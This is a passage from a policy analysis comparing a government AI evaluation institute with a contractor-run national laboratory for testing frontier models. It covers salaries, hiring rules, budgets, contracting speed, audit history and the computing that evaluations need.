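The limit applies to contractors' employees across the executive branch (White House, 2024), so it also covers those who work for the contractors that run national laboratories. An agency head can waive it, and the FAR Council describes a narrow exception for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills the agency needs to keep.

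The Energy Department can also appoint up to 60 experts, at salaries up to $228,000 in 2026, under the U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*. They would be federal employees rather than laboratory staff, but they could supervise a laboratory's AI testing.

### How much do AI companies pay?

The Federation of American Scientists says in its proposal for NAIL that new PhDs at AI companies often receive total compensation of twice the usual federal pay cap, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. At 2026 rates, that is $394,400 for a new PhD and at least $986,000 for a senior researcher.

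These figures are hard to check because the memo doesn't name the companies or state how many of their researchers are paid this much. Total compensation can include shares of uncertain value in a private company, while the federal cap covers salary but not pensions or health insurance. A full comparison might therefore show a smaller gap.

In another respect, the memo probably understates the pay gap for new PhDs, because few would start at the federal cap. CAISI's upper pay band requires experience leading technical teams. An offer of $394,400 is more than three times the bottom of CAISI's advertised pay range.

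The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also thinks the pay gap is a problem. He told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He didn't say how much more. The gap is surely real, but the Federation's multiples are best read as rough estimates.

### One researcher, several offers

Suppose a researcher with a new doctorate in machine learning has a company offer of $394,400. The table compares that offer with the most each public employer could offer for a suitable post. It assumes that the UK institute would hire the researcher at its level 4 and that a pound is worth $1.33.

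| Employer | Maximum in 2026 | Share of the company offer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ordinary post | $197,200 | 50% |
| CAISI, using one of NIST's 15 expert posts | $292,300 | 74% |
| UK AISI, level 4 | £95,000, or about $126,000 | 32% |
| FFRDC or national laboratory | Government reimburses up to $695,000 | 100%, if the budget allows |
| AI company | $394,400 | 100% |

The two CAISI figures make government pay look more competitive than it is. CAISI would probably offer a new PhD less than the ordinary maximum, and would be wise to save its expert posts for more experienced people. The FFRDC figure is a legal limit and gives little indication of what an operator would choose to pay.

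A few years later, a company might offer the same researcher $986,000. An FFRDC could match the offer, and the government would reimburse $695,000 of it. The operator would have to cover the remaining $291,000 from its fee, a donor or its other income. Its sponsor could grant an exception and reimburse the full salary, but an agency head might not want to defend reimbursing more than three times the Vice President's salary.

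The FFRDC's advantage is therefore greatest for people who would cost between about $200,000 and $700,000. It could be very useful for hiring experienced engineers and early-career researchers, but it would help less with the few people companies value most.

### Permission to pay and money to pay

The Software Engineering Institute, which the Federation uses as its benchmark for a full-sized NAIL, has a budget of about $130 million a year and some 700 staff, or about $186,000 per employee. That is less than the top ordinary federal salary, and that money also has to cover benefits, computers, buildings and travel, so average pay must be lower still.

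Some salaries at the institute may be well above the average, since it also employs administrators and junior staff. But a center with the same budget could not pay everyone at AI-company rates. Paying 700 people $394,400 each would cost $276 million, more than twice the budget.

The center could pay industry salaries to a smaller group. Paying 100 researchers $394,400 each would cost about $39 million, leaving about $151,000 per person to cover all the costs of the other 600. The center could also employ far fewer people. NAIL's supporters would have to say which they want, because a budget modeled on the Software Engineering Institute's would not cover industry salaries for a staff as large as the institute's.

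CAISI has the same problem on a smaller scale. Filling 15 expert posts at $292,300 would cost nearly $4.4 million a year in salaries, or 44% of its $10 million appropriation. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act's $20 million a year, the share would fall to 22%. If Congress authorized many more of these posts without more money, CAISI would have to leave some empty or employ fewer people in other jobs.

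### Hiring speed and citizenship

CAISI can already avoid part of the normal federal hiring process. NIST issued the February notice under "direct-hire authority", which allows faster recruiting for jobs with too few candidates, and cited a "severe shortage". When NIST expanded its use of this authority, ExecutiveGov reported that managers could bypass some hiring-preference rules, such as those for veterans.

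The February vacancy was open for 20 days, and assessing the applicants and making an offer could then have taken CAISI much longer. An FFRDC's operator could approach a researcher directly and negotiate without posting a federal vacancy. This would save time at an existing center, but the savings would be small compared with the two to three years a new center would need to open.

Citizenship requirements may matter more than hiring speed. NIST's December 2025 notice, *Apply on USAJobs*, required US citizenship for a research job at CAISI, even though the work included guidelines and papers for publication. Many AI researchers in the US are not citizens. An FFRDC could hire some of them for unclassified work if its sponsor and the export-control rules allowed it.

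The UK has already relaxed its rules in this way. UK AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But some of its jobs need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or at least ten for the highest level. An advertisement for work on chemical and biological risks, reproduced on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, says that the vetting largely restricts the job to UK nationals. An American center would face similar limits, so it would gain less from foreign recruitment if most of its tests were classified.

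### Shares in AI companies

Researchers who leave an AI company often keep shares in it, which the Federation mentions as a further difficulty for government hiring. Federal law generally bars government employees from working on matters that would affect their financial interests, although they can sometimes get a waiver or sell the investment. Selling may be difficult if the company is private, and a researcher who expects the shares to rise may not want to sell.

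A contractor's employees are not subject to the same law, so an FFRDC could be more flexible about what they own. It would still have to avoid conflicts of interest, and developers would object if someone with shares in a rival tested their models. The center could bar such employees from working on particular companies' models, but that would be hard in a small team. If it required everyone to sell their shares, it would lose much of its hiring advantage over CAISI.

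### Freedom to publish

The Federation argues that freedom to publish would attract researchers. As evidence, it says that many top industry researchers have been looking for university jobs despite drastically lower salaries. If so, some of the people NAIL wants care about more than pay, and CAISI could recruit them too by offering the same freedom.

CAISI can't promise recruits that they can publish their work while the administration's ban on publishing its assessments lasts. The House bill would let CAISI's director publish evaluations, subject to NIST's internal review. It would also require CAISI to get a company's consent before publishing information the company supplied. An FFRDC might have more freedom to publish general research, but its sponsor could still restrict what it published about particular models.

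### Tours of duty

Kratsios told the House hearing that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a limited period in government before they return to other work. This would make a pay cut easier to accept. A researcher who gave up $200,000 a year for two years would still lose $400,000, but that is much less than they would lose over a whole career in government.

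CAISI already brings in experts as guest researchers and through nonprofits, as well as by ordinary hiring, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. NIST can also pay temporary experts and consultants by the day. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* lists rates of about $349 to $630 and says a higher rate within the scale may be justified to match someone's private salary. Even the top rate comes to only about $164,000 over a full working year.

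The House bill would require regular reports on CAISI's staffing gaps and whether temporary staff from other agencies or outside organizations could fill them. It would also let CAISI exchange staff with institutes in friendly countries. The Senate bill is stricter about temporary fellows who are not federal employees. They would have to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental functions, and inspectors general would check each year who pays them.

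FFRDCs can also borrow staff, as the Software Engineering Institute has. But frequent departures would be a problem for any testing organization. New staff need time to learn how the tests work, and a test that only its author understands is of little use after the author leaves.

### Whom the institutes have recruited

The US institute recruited well at first. Government Executive (2024) reports that Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, joined in April 2024. Adam Russell came from the University of Southern California, Rob Reich from Stanford and Mara Campbell from another part of the Commerce Department. MeriTalk adds that Mark Latonero became head of international engagement, joining director Elizabeth Kelly and chief technology officer Elham Tabassi.

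The institute's hires are good evidence that respected researchers will work for the government, but weaker evidence that the government can compete with AI companies for staff. Christiano had already moved from OpenAI to a nonprofit, and universities generally pay less than frontier developers. The institute also needed only a handful of leaders. An organization that needed 100 engineers would have to recruit many people with less interest in public service.

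Christiano was still at CAISI in July 2026, more than two years after his appointment, according to Transformer. Kelly no longer leads it. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, but the White House removed him after four days. His case suggests that CAISI could attract someone from a frontier company, and that higher pay would not have kept him there.

The UK institute has also recruited from inside government. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director, according to Transformer. The appointment would have brought useful security experience, though an interim director is also a sign of turnover in the institute's leadership. Neither institute appears to publish how many researchers leave each year or why, so it's hard to say how much low pay has hurt retention.

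### Do mission and access matter more than pay?

Supporters of in-government institutes can argue that the best researchers want to influence important decisions and see models that outsiders can't. UK AISI recruits on this basis. A September 2026 advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, offers "direct lines" to the prime minister's office and work with frontier developers and governments. The institute's size suggests that this appeal works, though the advertisement alone can't show that it does.

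Most UK AISI offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $86,000 to $193,000 at the exchange rate used above), including a special allowance for technical staff. CAISI's advertised range is higher at both ends, yet it has less than a third as many staff. Low pay therefore can't be the main reason CAISI is small. Its much smaller budget is a more likely explanation.

But the British government has used pay as well as mission to recruit. For level 4 researchers, UK AISI has advertised a base salary of £42,495 plus a technical allowance of £42,505 to £52,505, which more than doubles their pay. It can also hire foreigners, and it may face less competition in London than CAISI does in San Francisco.

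An FFRDC would offer better pay but perhaps less influence. Its findings would reach senior officials through a sponsor, while UK AISI has direct access to the prime minister. CAISI also has little influence, judging by the decision to suspend Anthropic's models. Researchers who want to affect such decisions might not find CAISI or an FFRDC very attractive.

If the White House gave CAISI more influence and Congress gave it more money, CAISI could probably grow a good deal without matching industry pay. It would still struggle to hire people who want several times the federal pay cap, and an FFRDC would have an advantage in hiring some of them. Congress will have to decide by August 2027, long before a new center could open, whether to extend NIST's expert posts.

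## What would it cost, and how slow is its contracting?

A small program for testing frontier models would cost roughly $20 million to $50 million a year, and a large one $70 million to $155 million. Most of these figures are guesses, and they give little reason to think a contractor would cost much more or less than the government. An FFRDC can probably buy computing or outside help faster than an agency, but only if its sponsor has already approved and funded the work.

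### The stated budgets

The most careful estimate is for CAISI rather than for an FFRDC. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, listed the tasks the administration has given CAISI and estimated how many people each would need. It talked to evaluation organizations and compared its numbers with staffing at UK AISI. IFP estimated that a "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, could run basic tests of new models for the main risks, while an "equipped" one, at $84 million, could do everything on the list. The president's budget requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the cost of the limited version.

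The Federation of American Scientists gives much less detail on the cost of NAIL. It offers a rough figure for the TACK prototype and only the Software Engineering Institute's budget as a guide to the cost of the full laboratory. The federation's memo on CAISI+ gives wide ranges for the cost of setting up and running the organization. The five-year totals below are simple sums.

| Plan | Run by | Start-up | Yearly cost | Five years |
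|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI at its 2026 funding | Government | None | About $15 million | $75 million |
| Limited CAISI | Government | Not stated | $26 million | $130 million |
| Equipped CAISI | Government | Not stated | $84 million | $420 million |
| CAISI+ | Government | $155–275 million | $67–155 million | $490 million–$1.05 billion |
| Liu's plan | Existing defense FFRDCs | $30–75 million, including the first year's work | $20–50 million after that | $110–275 million |
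| TACK | New FFRDC | Not stated | A few tens of millions | Perhaps $100 million or more |
| Full NAIL | New FFRDC | Not stated | About $130 million, by comparison | $650 million |

Liu's plan is cheap partly because the four defense centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. CAISI+ would have to build a highly secure computing facility, which helps explain its large start-up cost. NAIL would need buildings and equipment too, so its five-year total is probably too low.

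IFP's estimate may also be low. IFP assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. That seems optimistic when models keep becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. On the other hand, IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as the UK does. That figure is a poor guide to need, because a bigger government budget doesn't mean there are more models to test.

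### Working through the plan for existing centers

Liu's plan is the only FFRDC proposal with both a budget and a staffing estimate. It would need 38 to 58 staff years of technical work each year. Of these, 20 to 30 would go to running evaluations, 12 to 18 to building secure test systems, and 6 to 10 to writing and delivering reports.

After the first year, the center would cost about $530,000 per staff year at the low end ($20 million for 38 staff) and $860,000 at the high end ($50 million for 58), including computing and facilities as well as pay. The first year would cost $790,000 to $1.3 million per staff year.

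Each of the plan's 15 to 30 evaluations a year would cost very roughly $1.3 million to $1.7 million. Each would also take 1 to 1.3 person-years of testing. The June 2026 executive order allows 30 days, so a center would need 12 to 16 people working on one model to finish in time. A team of 20 to 30 could handle only one or two models at a time, but developers often release models within weeks of each other.

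Liu calls the staffing figure "very general and hypothetical" and says the Defense Department and the centers would have to make a formal cost estimate. The department doesn't publish how many staff years each center gets or how many a project uses. Liu suggests a smaller one-year pilot if the department can't find the launch money.

Liu compares the plan's staffing with the ceiling of 6,053 staff years across all the defense centers. The plan would use between 0.6% and just under 1% of that. The Department of Defense's overview, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, lists the same ceiling as "current" but gives no year.

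The plan also looks harder to fit under the ceiling because, according to the overview, 1,148 staff years are reserved for study and analysis centers, and none of Liu's four centers is in that category. The plan would have to draw on the other 4,905 staff years and would use 0.8% to 1.2% of them. The Department of Defense says sponsors request far more each year than the ceiling allows. Even a small AI program would therefore displace other work unless Congress raised the limit.

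The legal limit may no longer be 6,053 staff years. Gallo cites the fiscal 2026 defense spending law as an example of the yearly cap on staff time, but the Senate committee's version of that law capped the centers' technical staff costs at $2.886 billion instead of limiting staff years. It also exempted staff funded by the national and military intelligence programs. If the final law kept that exemption, the NSA might be able to pay for some AI testing outside the cap. Congress sets the limit every year, so a plan that fits this year's limit may exceed next year's.

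The two ceilings, $2.886 billion and 6,053 staff years, work out to about $477,000 per staff year, which can be roughly compared with the cost of government staff. IFP allows $350,000 for each CAISI employee, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. Adding support staff and IFP's further 10% for overhead brings that to about $425,000 to $450,000 per technical employee. On these numbers an FFRDC would cost about a tenth more, but the margin of error is surely larger than the difference. The gap would widen if an FFRDC used its freedom to pay AI researchers much more.

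### Orders, overhead and fees

An FFRDC usually has no general budget to spend as it likes. At the defense centers, the sponsor must approve all work before it goes on contract, as Gallo explains. An office that wants a test from one of these centers needs both money and a share of the center's limited staff years. A civilian center like NIST's has no ceiling on staff years, but it still depends on task orders.

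Money from other agencies can help, but the Energy Department requires an in-depth review before one of its Office of Science laboratories takes on outside work beyond a threshold tied to 20% of the laboratory's operating budget. The review is meant to protect the department's own research. A large laboratory could probably take on a $50 million testing program without crossing the threshold, unless it already did a lot of outside work.

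IFP notes that other agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, a law on purchases between agencies, or lend it staff without charge. IFP considers these stopgaps too small to fund even a limited CAISI.

The price of an order includes more than the testers' time. The Department of Energy's *Institutional Cost Reporting* (2017), an appendix to a laboratory contract, lists purchases of goods and basic services, subcontracts for professional services, and the operator's management fee as separate costs of the contract. Pay is usually the largest cost. GAO reviewed centers sponsored by the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation and found that many spent more than half their funding on compensation.

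Overhead pays for things the center's projects share, such as accountants, security and buildings. If a center bought $2 million of cloud computing and charged a hypothetical 10% for overhead and a 5% fee, the government would pay about $2.3 million. A sponsor can negotiate lower rates for large purchases that need little work from the center. Government employees have overhead too, as IFP's multiplier of 1.8 shows.

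A fee gives the operator some money for costs that the government won't reimburse. The U.S. Congress restricts how defense centers use it. Under the Senate text, a center could not use department funds, through a fee or otherwise, to cover cost overruns or to build new buildings away from military installations. A defense center that needed such a building for AI testing would have to pay for it with other money.

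### Buying computing in a hurry

Suppose a developer offers a model for 30 days and the testers need another $2 million of cloud computing to examine it properly.

CAISI's researchers would describe what they need and confirm that the money is available. A NIST contracting officer would then choose how to buy it. If the government already had a suitable contract with a cloud provider, the officer could place an order under it, perhaps within days or weeks. A new competition could easily take longer than the 30 days. Federal law lets agencies limit competition when a need is urgent, but the officer must justify this in writing, and poor planning is not an acceptable reason.

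An FFRDC's operator could buy the computing through its own purchasing office if the existing task order covered the work and had enough money. It would still have to show that the price was reasonable, and it might need the government's consent for a large subcontract. But a cloud company that lost the business generally couldn't protest to GAO, because GAO rarely hears disputes about subcontracts. The operator could probably complete the purchase in time.

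If the task order didn't cover the purchase, the FFRDC could be slower than CAISI because the purchase would go through two bureaucracies instead of one. The sponsor would have to change the order or issue a new one before the operator could start buying.

Hiring an outside team to attack a model's safeguards is similar. CAISI would need a services contract, while an FFRDC could use a subcontract or reassign its own staff. Reassigning staff would be quickest, which is an advantage of a large center. But with an outside team, either buyer would have to check for conflicts of interest, and the developer would have to agree to let the team use its model. These steps might take longer than the contracting.

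Nobody seems to have published comparable purchase times for CAISI and an FFRDC, so the size of the advantage is unknown. It would depend heavily on how the sponsor wrote the order. One broad order for a year of testing, with some money held back for surprises, would let the center act quickly. A separate order for each model would lose most of that speed. CAISI could also get much of the same speed by arranging cloud and testing contracts in advance. IFP's budget sets aside money for contracting equal to 10% of staff and overhead costs and 8% of computing costs.

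### What auditors have found

FFRDCs have long drawn complaints about their cost. According to Gallo, a Senate subcommittee in 1992 blamed an "inadequate, inconsistent patchwork" of financial controls for the waste or misuse of millions of dollars. GAO's *Federal Research* later found that agencies oversaw their centers in different ways and did not regularly share what worked.

More recent reviews found that some sponsors know little about their centers' performance. In 2022 GAO reported that the Pentagon office in charge of the defense centers did not get yearly information on how well they were doing, which made it harder to spot duplicated work or move resources. GAO recommended that the next revision of *DoDI 5000.77* (2018), the Department of Defense's rules for the centers, require sponsors to supply the information. In its 2024 review of Homeland Security, GAO found that officials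 analyzed users' ratings but did not thoroughly analyze their written comments.

Some findings are more favorable. GAO reviewed centers sponsored by the Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation, and found that the agencies used several kinds of performance review and had processes for checking contractors' pay. The agencies sent GAO technical corrections but no formal reply.

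The Energy Department has had the most expensive problems. GAO has listed the department's contract management as at high risk of waste and fraud since the early 1990s, although in 2009 it narrowed the warning to large contracts and projects in two parts of the department. One of them, the National Nuclear Security Administration, manages three FFRDCs. In 2004, mishandled classified data and a laser accident shut Los Alamos for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. An unrelated AI testing team there would presumably have had to stop work too.

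Other reviewers think the department supervises its laboratories too closely. In 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation, which seldom agree, complained that a "long and growing chain of command" added delay and cost by checking decisions that laboratory managers should make. The department had been trying since 2002 to rely more on data from the laboratories' own management systems, but the National Academy of Public Administration warned in 2013 that the quality of those systems varied.

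Both complaints can be right, because a sponsor can approve every purchase and still not know whether the research is any good. For AI testing, it would make more sense for the sponsor to leave routine purchases to the operator and check a sample of the tests instead. That would take experts inside government, and CAISI has few of them.

The centers have also been criticized for a lack of competition, which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, said in 1997 was "not justified" for much of their work. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges past concerns about whether agencies properly consider alternatives when they renew an operator's contract. An AI center's operator could become especially hard to replace, because it would know the test systems and have the developers' trust. The government could reduce this problem by owning the test code and data from the start.

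Mission creep is harder to prevent. An Energy Department task force warned in 1995 that the department's laboratories should not expand into fields where others already worked effectively. Agencies would be tempted to use an AI testing center for general help with AI, as military offices came to use the Software Engineering Institute. The cap on staff years forces defense centers to make some choices about which work to take. A Commerce center would need limits in its sponsoring agreement and a sponsor willing to turn work away.

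Liu replies that these criticisms concern governance and cost, and that such problems don't significantly reduce the centers' technical ability. The centers GAO criticized may have done excellent work, but GAO's point was partly that sponsors couldn't tell whether they had. This matters more for AI testing than for most research, because the field has few settled ways to recognize a good test.

### The case for steady funding

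Federal rules require a long relationship between an FFRDC and its sponsor. Gallo notes that stability helps the center attract good staff, and that a center that knows its sponsor well can respond quickly and give independent advice. The rules encourage long contracts for the same reasons. An AI center would benefit too. For example, a team that has tested several generations of a company's models should notice changes that a new team would miss.

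The contract alone doesn't provide that stability, because Congress still sets funding each year. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Senate committee's fiscal 2017 defense spending plan would cut the centers' funding by $55.8 million and limit their staff time.

An institute inside government could also have steady funding. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that Congress authorize CAISI+ for five years and give it multi-year funding in its own budget line. GAO would review its effectiveness after three years, and the National Academies would study the quality of its science. This would provide much of what supporters want from an FFRDC contract, and the outside review would be more demanding than most centers get.

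CAISI's present funding is much less secure. Its loan from the Technology Modernization Fund covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI needed $5 million of new money for fiscal 2027 to stay the same size. NIST could contribute from its main research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which IFP considers flexible. Raising CAISI from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money from NIST's other laboratories.

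## Which computers would it use?

Most tests of a frontier model don't need a supercomputer. Testers can send prompts to the model on its developer's servers, and even running a complete copy takes only a few racks of AI chips. The national laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers, but the Energy Department bought the largest mainly to simulate physics. Most of the AI machines it has announced are not ready. A national laboratory would be most useful for classified tests and for research that needs a model's weights.

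### What testing needs

The simplest method is to send questions over the internet to a model running on the developer's servers. The tester needs an account, preferably one with weakened safeguards, and some ordinary computers to run the test and record the answers.

If a tester has a model's weights, it can run the model on its own accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in AI. CAISI did this in 2026 with DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model whose weights are public, using Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud. *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), from the technology site Doolpa, gives the model's size as 1.6 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, they fill 1.6 terabytes. An H200 holds 0.141 terabytes, so storing the weights alone takes 12 chips. Two standard servers of eight chips would leave room for the model's working data.

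Retraining a model takes more memory than running it. Testers retrain a model to see whether someone could remove its safeguards or bring out a hidden ability. The usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter because it stores several other numbers for each one. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need 25.6 terabytes, or 182 H200s, before counting working data, so 256 is a reasonable estimate. Another method trains a small add-on, leaves the original weights unchanged, and might need only 32 chips.

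Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from the calculations inside it. Recording those calculations takes little more hardware than running the model, but training tools to interpret them can occupy hundreds of chips. In its memo on CAISI+, the Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a cluster for verifying and evaluating frontier AI would need 128 to 512 GPUs. A serious interpretability program could probably use the whole cluster.

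The costs below assume a model the size of DeepSeek V4 and a cloud price of $4 an hour for each chip.

| Work | What the developer must provide | Chips | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | An account | None of the tester's own | $50,000 for 10 billion tokens at $5 per million |
| Running a copy | Weights | 16 | $46,000 a month |
| Retraining with an add-on | Weights, or a retraining service | 32 | $22,000 a week |
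| Retraining all the weights | Weights | 256 | $172,000 a week |
| Interpretability | Weights, or deep access on the developer's servers | 128–512 | $370,000–$1.5 million a month |

Developers keep the sizes of their closed models secret, and a model three times as large would need roughly three times the memory. Cloud prices also vary widely. But the estimates would have to be 100 times too low before most of this work needed one of the largest supercomputers.

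### A cyber test with 2,000 agent runs

Long agent runs, in which a model works through a task by itself for hours, use far more computing than a list of questions. Suppose testers want to know how well a new model can break into computer networks, and assume the following:

- The test has 200 tasks, and the model makes ten attempts at each, for 2,000 runs. CAISI and UK AISI made ten attempts in their joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on a simulated network that took 32 steps to break into.
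- Each run lasts five hours and uses 5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI's budget for its longer DeepSeek runs was 1 million "weighted" tokens, which count some tokens more heavily than others, so this allows for considerably longer tasks.
- The developer charges an average of $5 per million tokens.
- A copy of the model on 16 chips handles 10,000 tokens a second across all the runs in progress, and each chip costs $4 an hour.
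- Each run needs a simulated network to attack, which costs $2 an hour on ordinary servers.

The test uses 10 billion tokens. On the developer's servers, it would cost $70,000, with $50,000 for the tokens and $20,000 for the simulated networks. On the tester's own copy of the model, the work would take about 12 days and cost $38,000, with $18,000 for the chips and the same $20,000 for the networks. Both totals are small compared with the $1.3 million to $1.7 million that each evaluation would cost under Liu's plan for the defense centers, most of which would presumably pay for staff.

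The result depends heavily on how long the runs last. If each lasted 100 hours and used 100 million tokens, the runs would cost $1.4 million on the developer's servers or about $760,000 on the tester's own. They would take nearly eight months on 16 chips. To finish within the 30 days in the June executive order, the testers would need eight copies of the model on 128 chips. Testers who did this for every major release would want their own small cluster.

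### The laboratories' machines

Three of the laboratories' computers can perform more than a billion billion high-precision calculations a second. They are El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne.

The newer machines belong to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program to speed up science with AI. The main one in use so far is Lux at Oak Ridge, which opened to scientific users in November 2026. AMD supplies the chips and part of the money.

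| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Power | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | About 45,000 AMD MI300A | 29.7 MW | Running |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | About 38,000 AMD MI250X | 24.6 MW | Running |
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max | 38.7 MW | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | Not stated | Open to users |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Not stated | Due in 2026; still in planning in June |
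| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 200 MW | Planned |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not stated | Not stated | Due in 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not stated | Not stated | Due in 2028 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number not stated | Not stated | Due in 2028 |

The power figures for the three older machines come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The number of chips in El Capitan is an estimate based on the 11,340,000 processor cores listed in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a summary of the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. UChicago News' *Argonne National Laboratory opens ‘Aurora’ supercomputer to researchers* gives the exact number of chips in Aurora.

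Solstice, the biggest new machine, is also one of the least certain. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced Solstice and Equinox with Nvidia and Oracle, and said construction would start immediately. But in mid-2026 the laboratory's website still listed both as "in the planning stages". *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Argonne asked companies how they might help build a center with 100,000 GPUs. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money. The center may be Solstice under another name, since it is the same size and Nvidia is again a partner.

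The dates for Los Alamos are firmer but later. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) gives 2027 and 2028 for full deployment. An AI center that opened in 2029 could use these machines, but one that started testing in 2027 would have to rely on the laboratories' current computers.

### Why the rankings say little about AI

The TOP500 list ranks computers by how fast they solve a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. Physicists need that precision because small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. AI models usually work well with 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and chips can process these much faster. The Oak Ridge computing center, OLCF, rates each of Lux's chips at 5 petaflops (5 million billion calculations a second) with 8-bit numbers, 64 times the 78 teraflops it lists for 64-bit numbers.

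TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reports that Lux entered the list in 14th place, with about a sixth of Frontier's speed. Lux may well be better for AI, though. With about a tenth as many chips as Frontier, it peaks at 20 exaflops at 8 bits. Frontier's older chips, which were not designed for 8-bit AI arithmetic, reach roughly 15 exaflops at 16 bits.

The order also changes on a separate benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic. The Chinese machine LineShine is first on the main list but fourth on this benchmark, according to TOP500, and Aurora moves ahead of Frontier.

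The opposite mistake is to compare AI speeds with speeds on the main list. Nvidia's partners advertise 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox, while El Capitan scores 1.8 on that list. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* expects Solstice to beat El Capitan at AI work but warns that the numbers measure different kinds of arithmetic. Even AI exaflops are a poor guide to how quickly a model writes an answer, which often depends on how fast the chips can read the model's weights from memory.

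### Getting time on a laboratory machine

Researchers usually get time on Frontier or Aurora through competitions, many of them yearly, in which reviewers judge the proposed science. The laboratories reserve some time for other uses. A developer that offers a model for 30 days will not wait for the next competition, so testers would need time set aside before they knew which model they would test.

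On most supercomputers, testers would have to submit a job, wait for enough free chips and give them up when the time limit expires. Very large jobs tend to get priority on the large machines, since few other computers can run them. Agent tests need only a few dozen chips, but those chips must stay available for days. Lux would suit testers better because it also supports Kubernetes, software that can keep a model running continuously, as in a commercial service.

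Time on Lux is also for sale, but the smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 servers, or 320 chips, continuously. At $4 a chip-hour that would cost $5.6 million, although the department's rate may be quite different. The cyber test above needed only 16 chips for 12 days. A center could share a purchase among several projects, but at that price it would take more than half of CAISI's annual appropriation.

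Software could cause worse problems. Most AI developers write their code for chips from Nvidia, Google or Amazon, but Frontier, El Capitan and Lux use AMD's chips and Aurora uses Intel's. Testers can often move a model to different chips, but a mistake in the process may make the model perform badly without any obvious error. They might then report that a dangerous model was safe. CAISI guarded against this with DeepSeek V4 by repeating one of the developer's tests and checking that the scores matched. A laboratory would need to do the same for every model it moved, probably with the developer's help.

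Cyber tests also need a contained network that the agent can attack, and often administrator rights on the computers in it. Users of shared supercomputers rarely get those rights, because a mistake could affect everyone else's work. Keeping the machine off the internet would contain the agent, but testers would have to copy in every program and file the agent might legitimately need. These are good reasons to use a separate cluster, even at a laboratory with plenty of spare chips.

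Lux and Frontier have the same security level, which allows export-controlled data but not classified data. El Capitan does classified work, and Livermore has a smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, for unclassified research. Testers couldn't move a job freely between El Capitan and Tuolumne. Once a computer has handled classified data, returning it to open use is slow at best, and officials have to accredit each classified system separately.

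### Commercial clusters and the institutes' own resources

The laboratories' machines are small next to the industry's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, put the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW in September 2026. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together draw 93 MW when running the Top500 benchmark, about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have the computing power of about 2.1 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Lux is equal to roughly 10,000 H100s by its 8-bit rating.

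This gap matters less because NAIL's proposers don't want the government to train its own frontier models, and testing models is much cheaper than training them. The Federation argues that a testing cluster of a few hundred H100s could be enough, noting that Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. Chip supply is a more serious problem, because the big cloud companies are buying most of the new chips. TOP500 estimates that five of them owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a public buyer might face high prices and a long wait.

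CAISI rents chips as it needs them, which suits its irregular workload but uses up a small budget quickly. By November 2026 the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), but its budget was still only $10 million a year. At $4 per chip per hour, that would rent 285 chips around the clock and leave nothing for staff.

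UK AISI is better placed because the British government promised it priority on the country's public AI computers when founding the institute in 2023. One of these is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, more accelerators than Lux has. The institute was promised this priority as part of a government department, so the US could presumably give CAISI similar rights at the national laboratories without moving it or hiring a contractor.

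### Do the laboratories have the computing?

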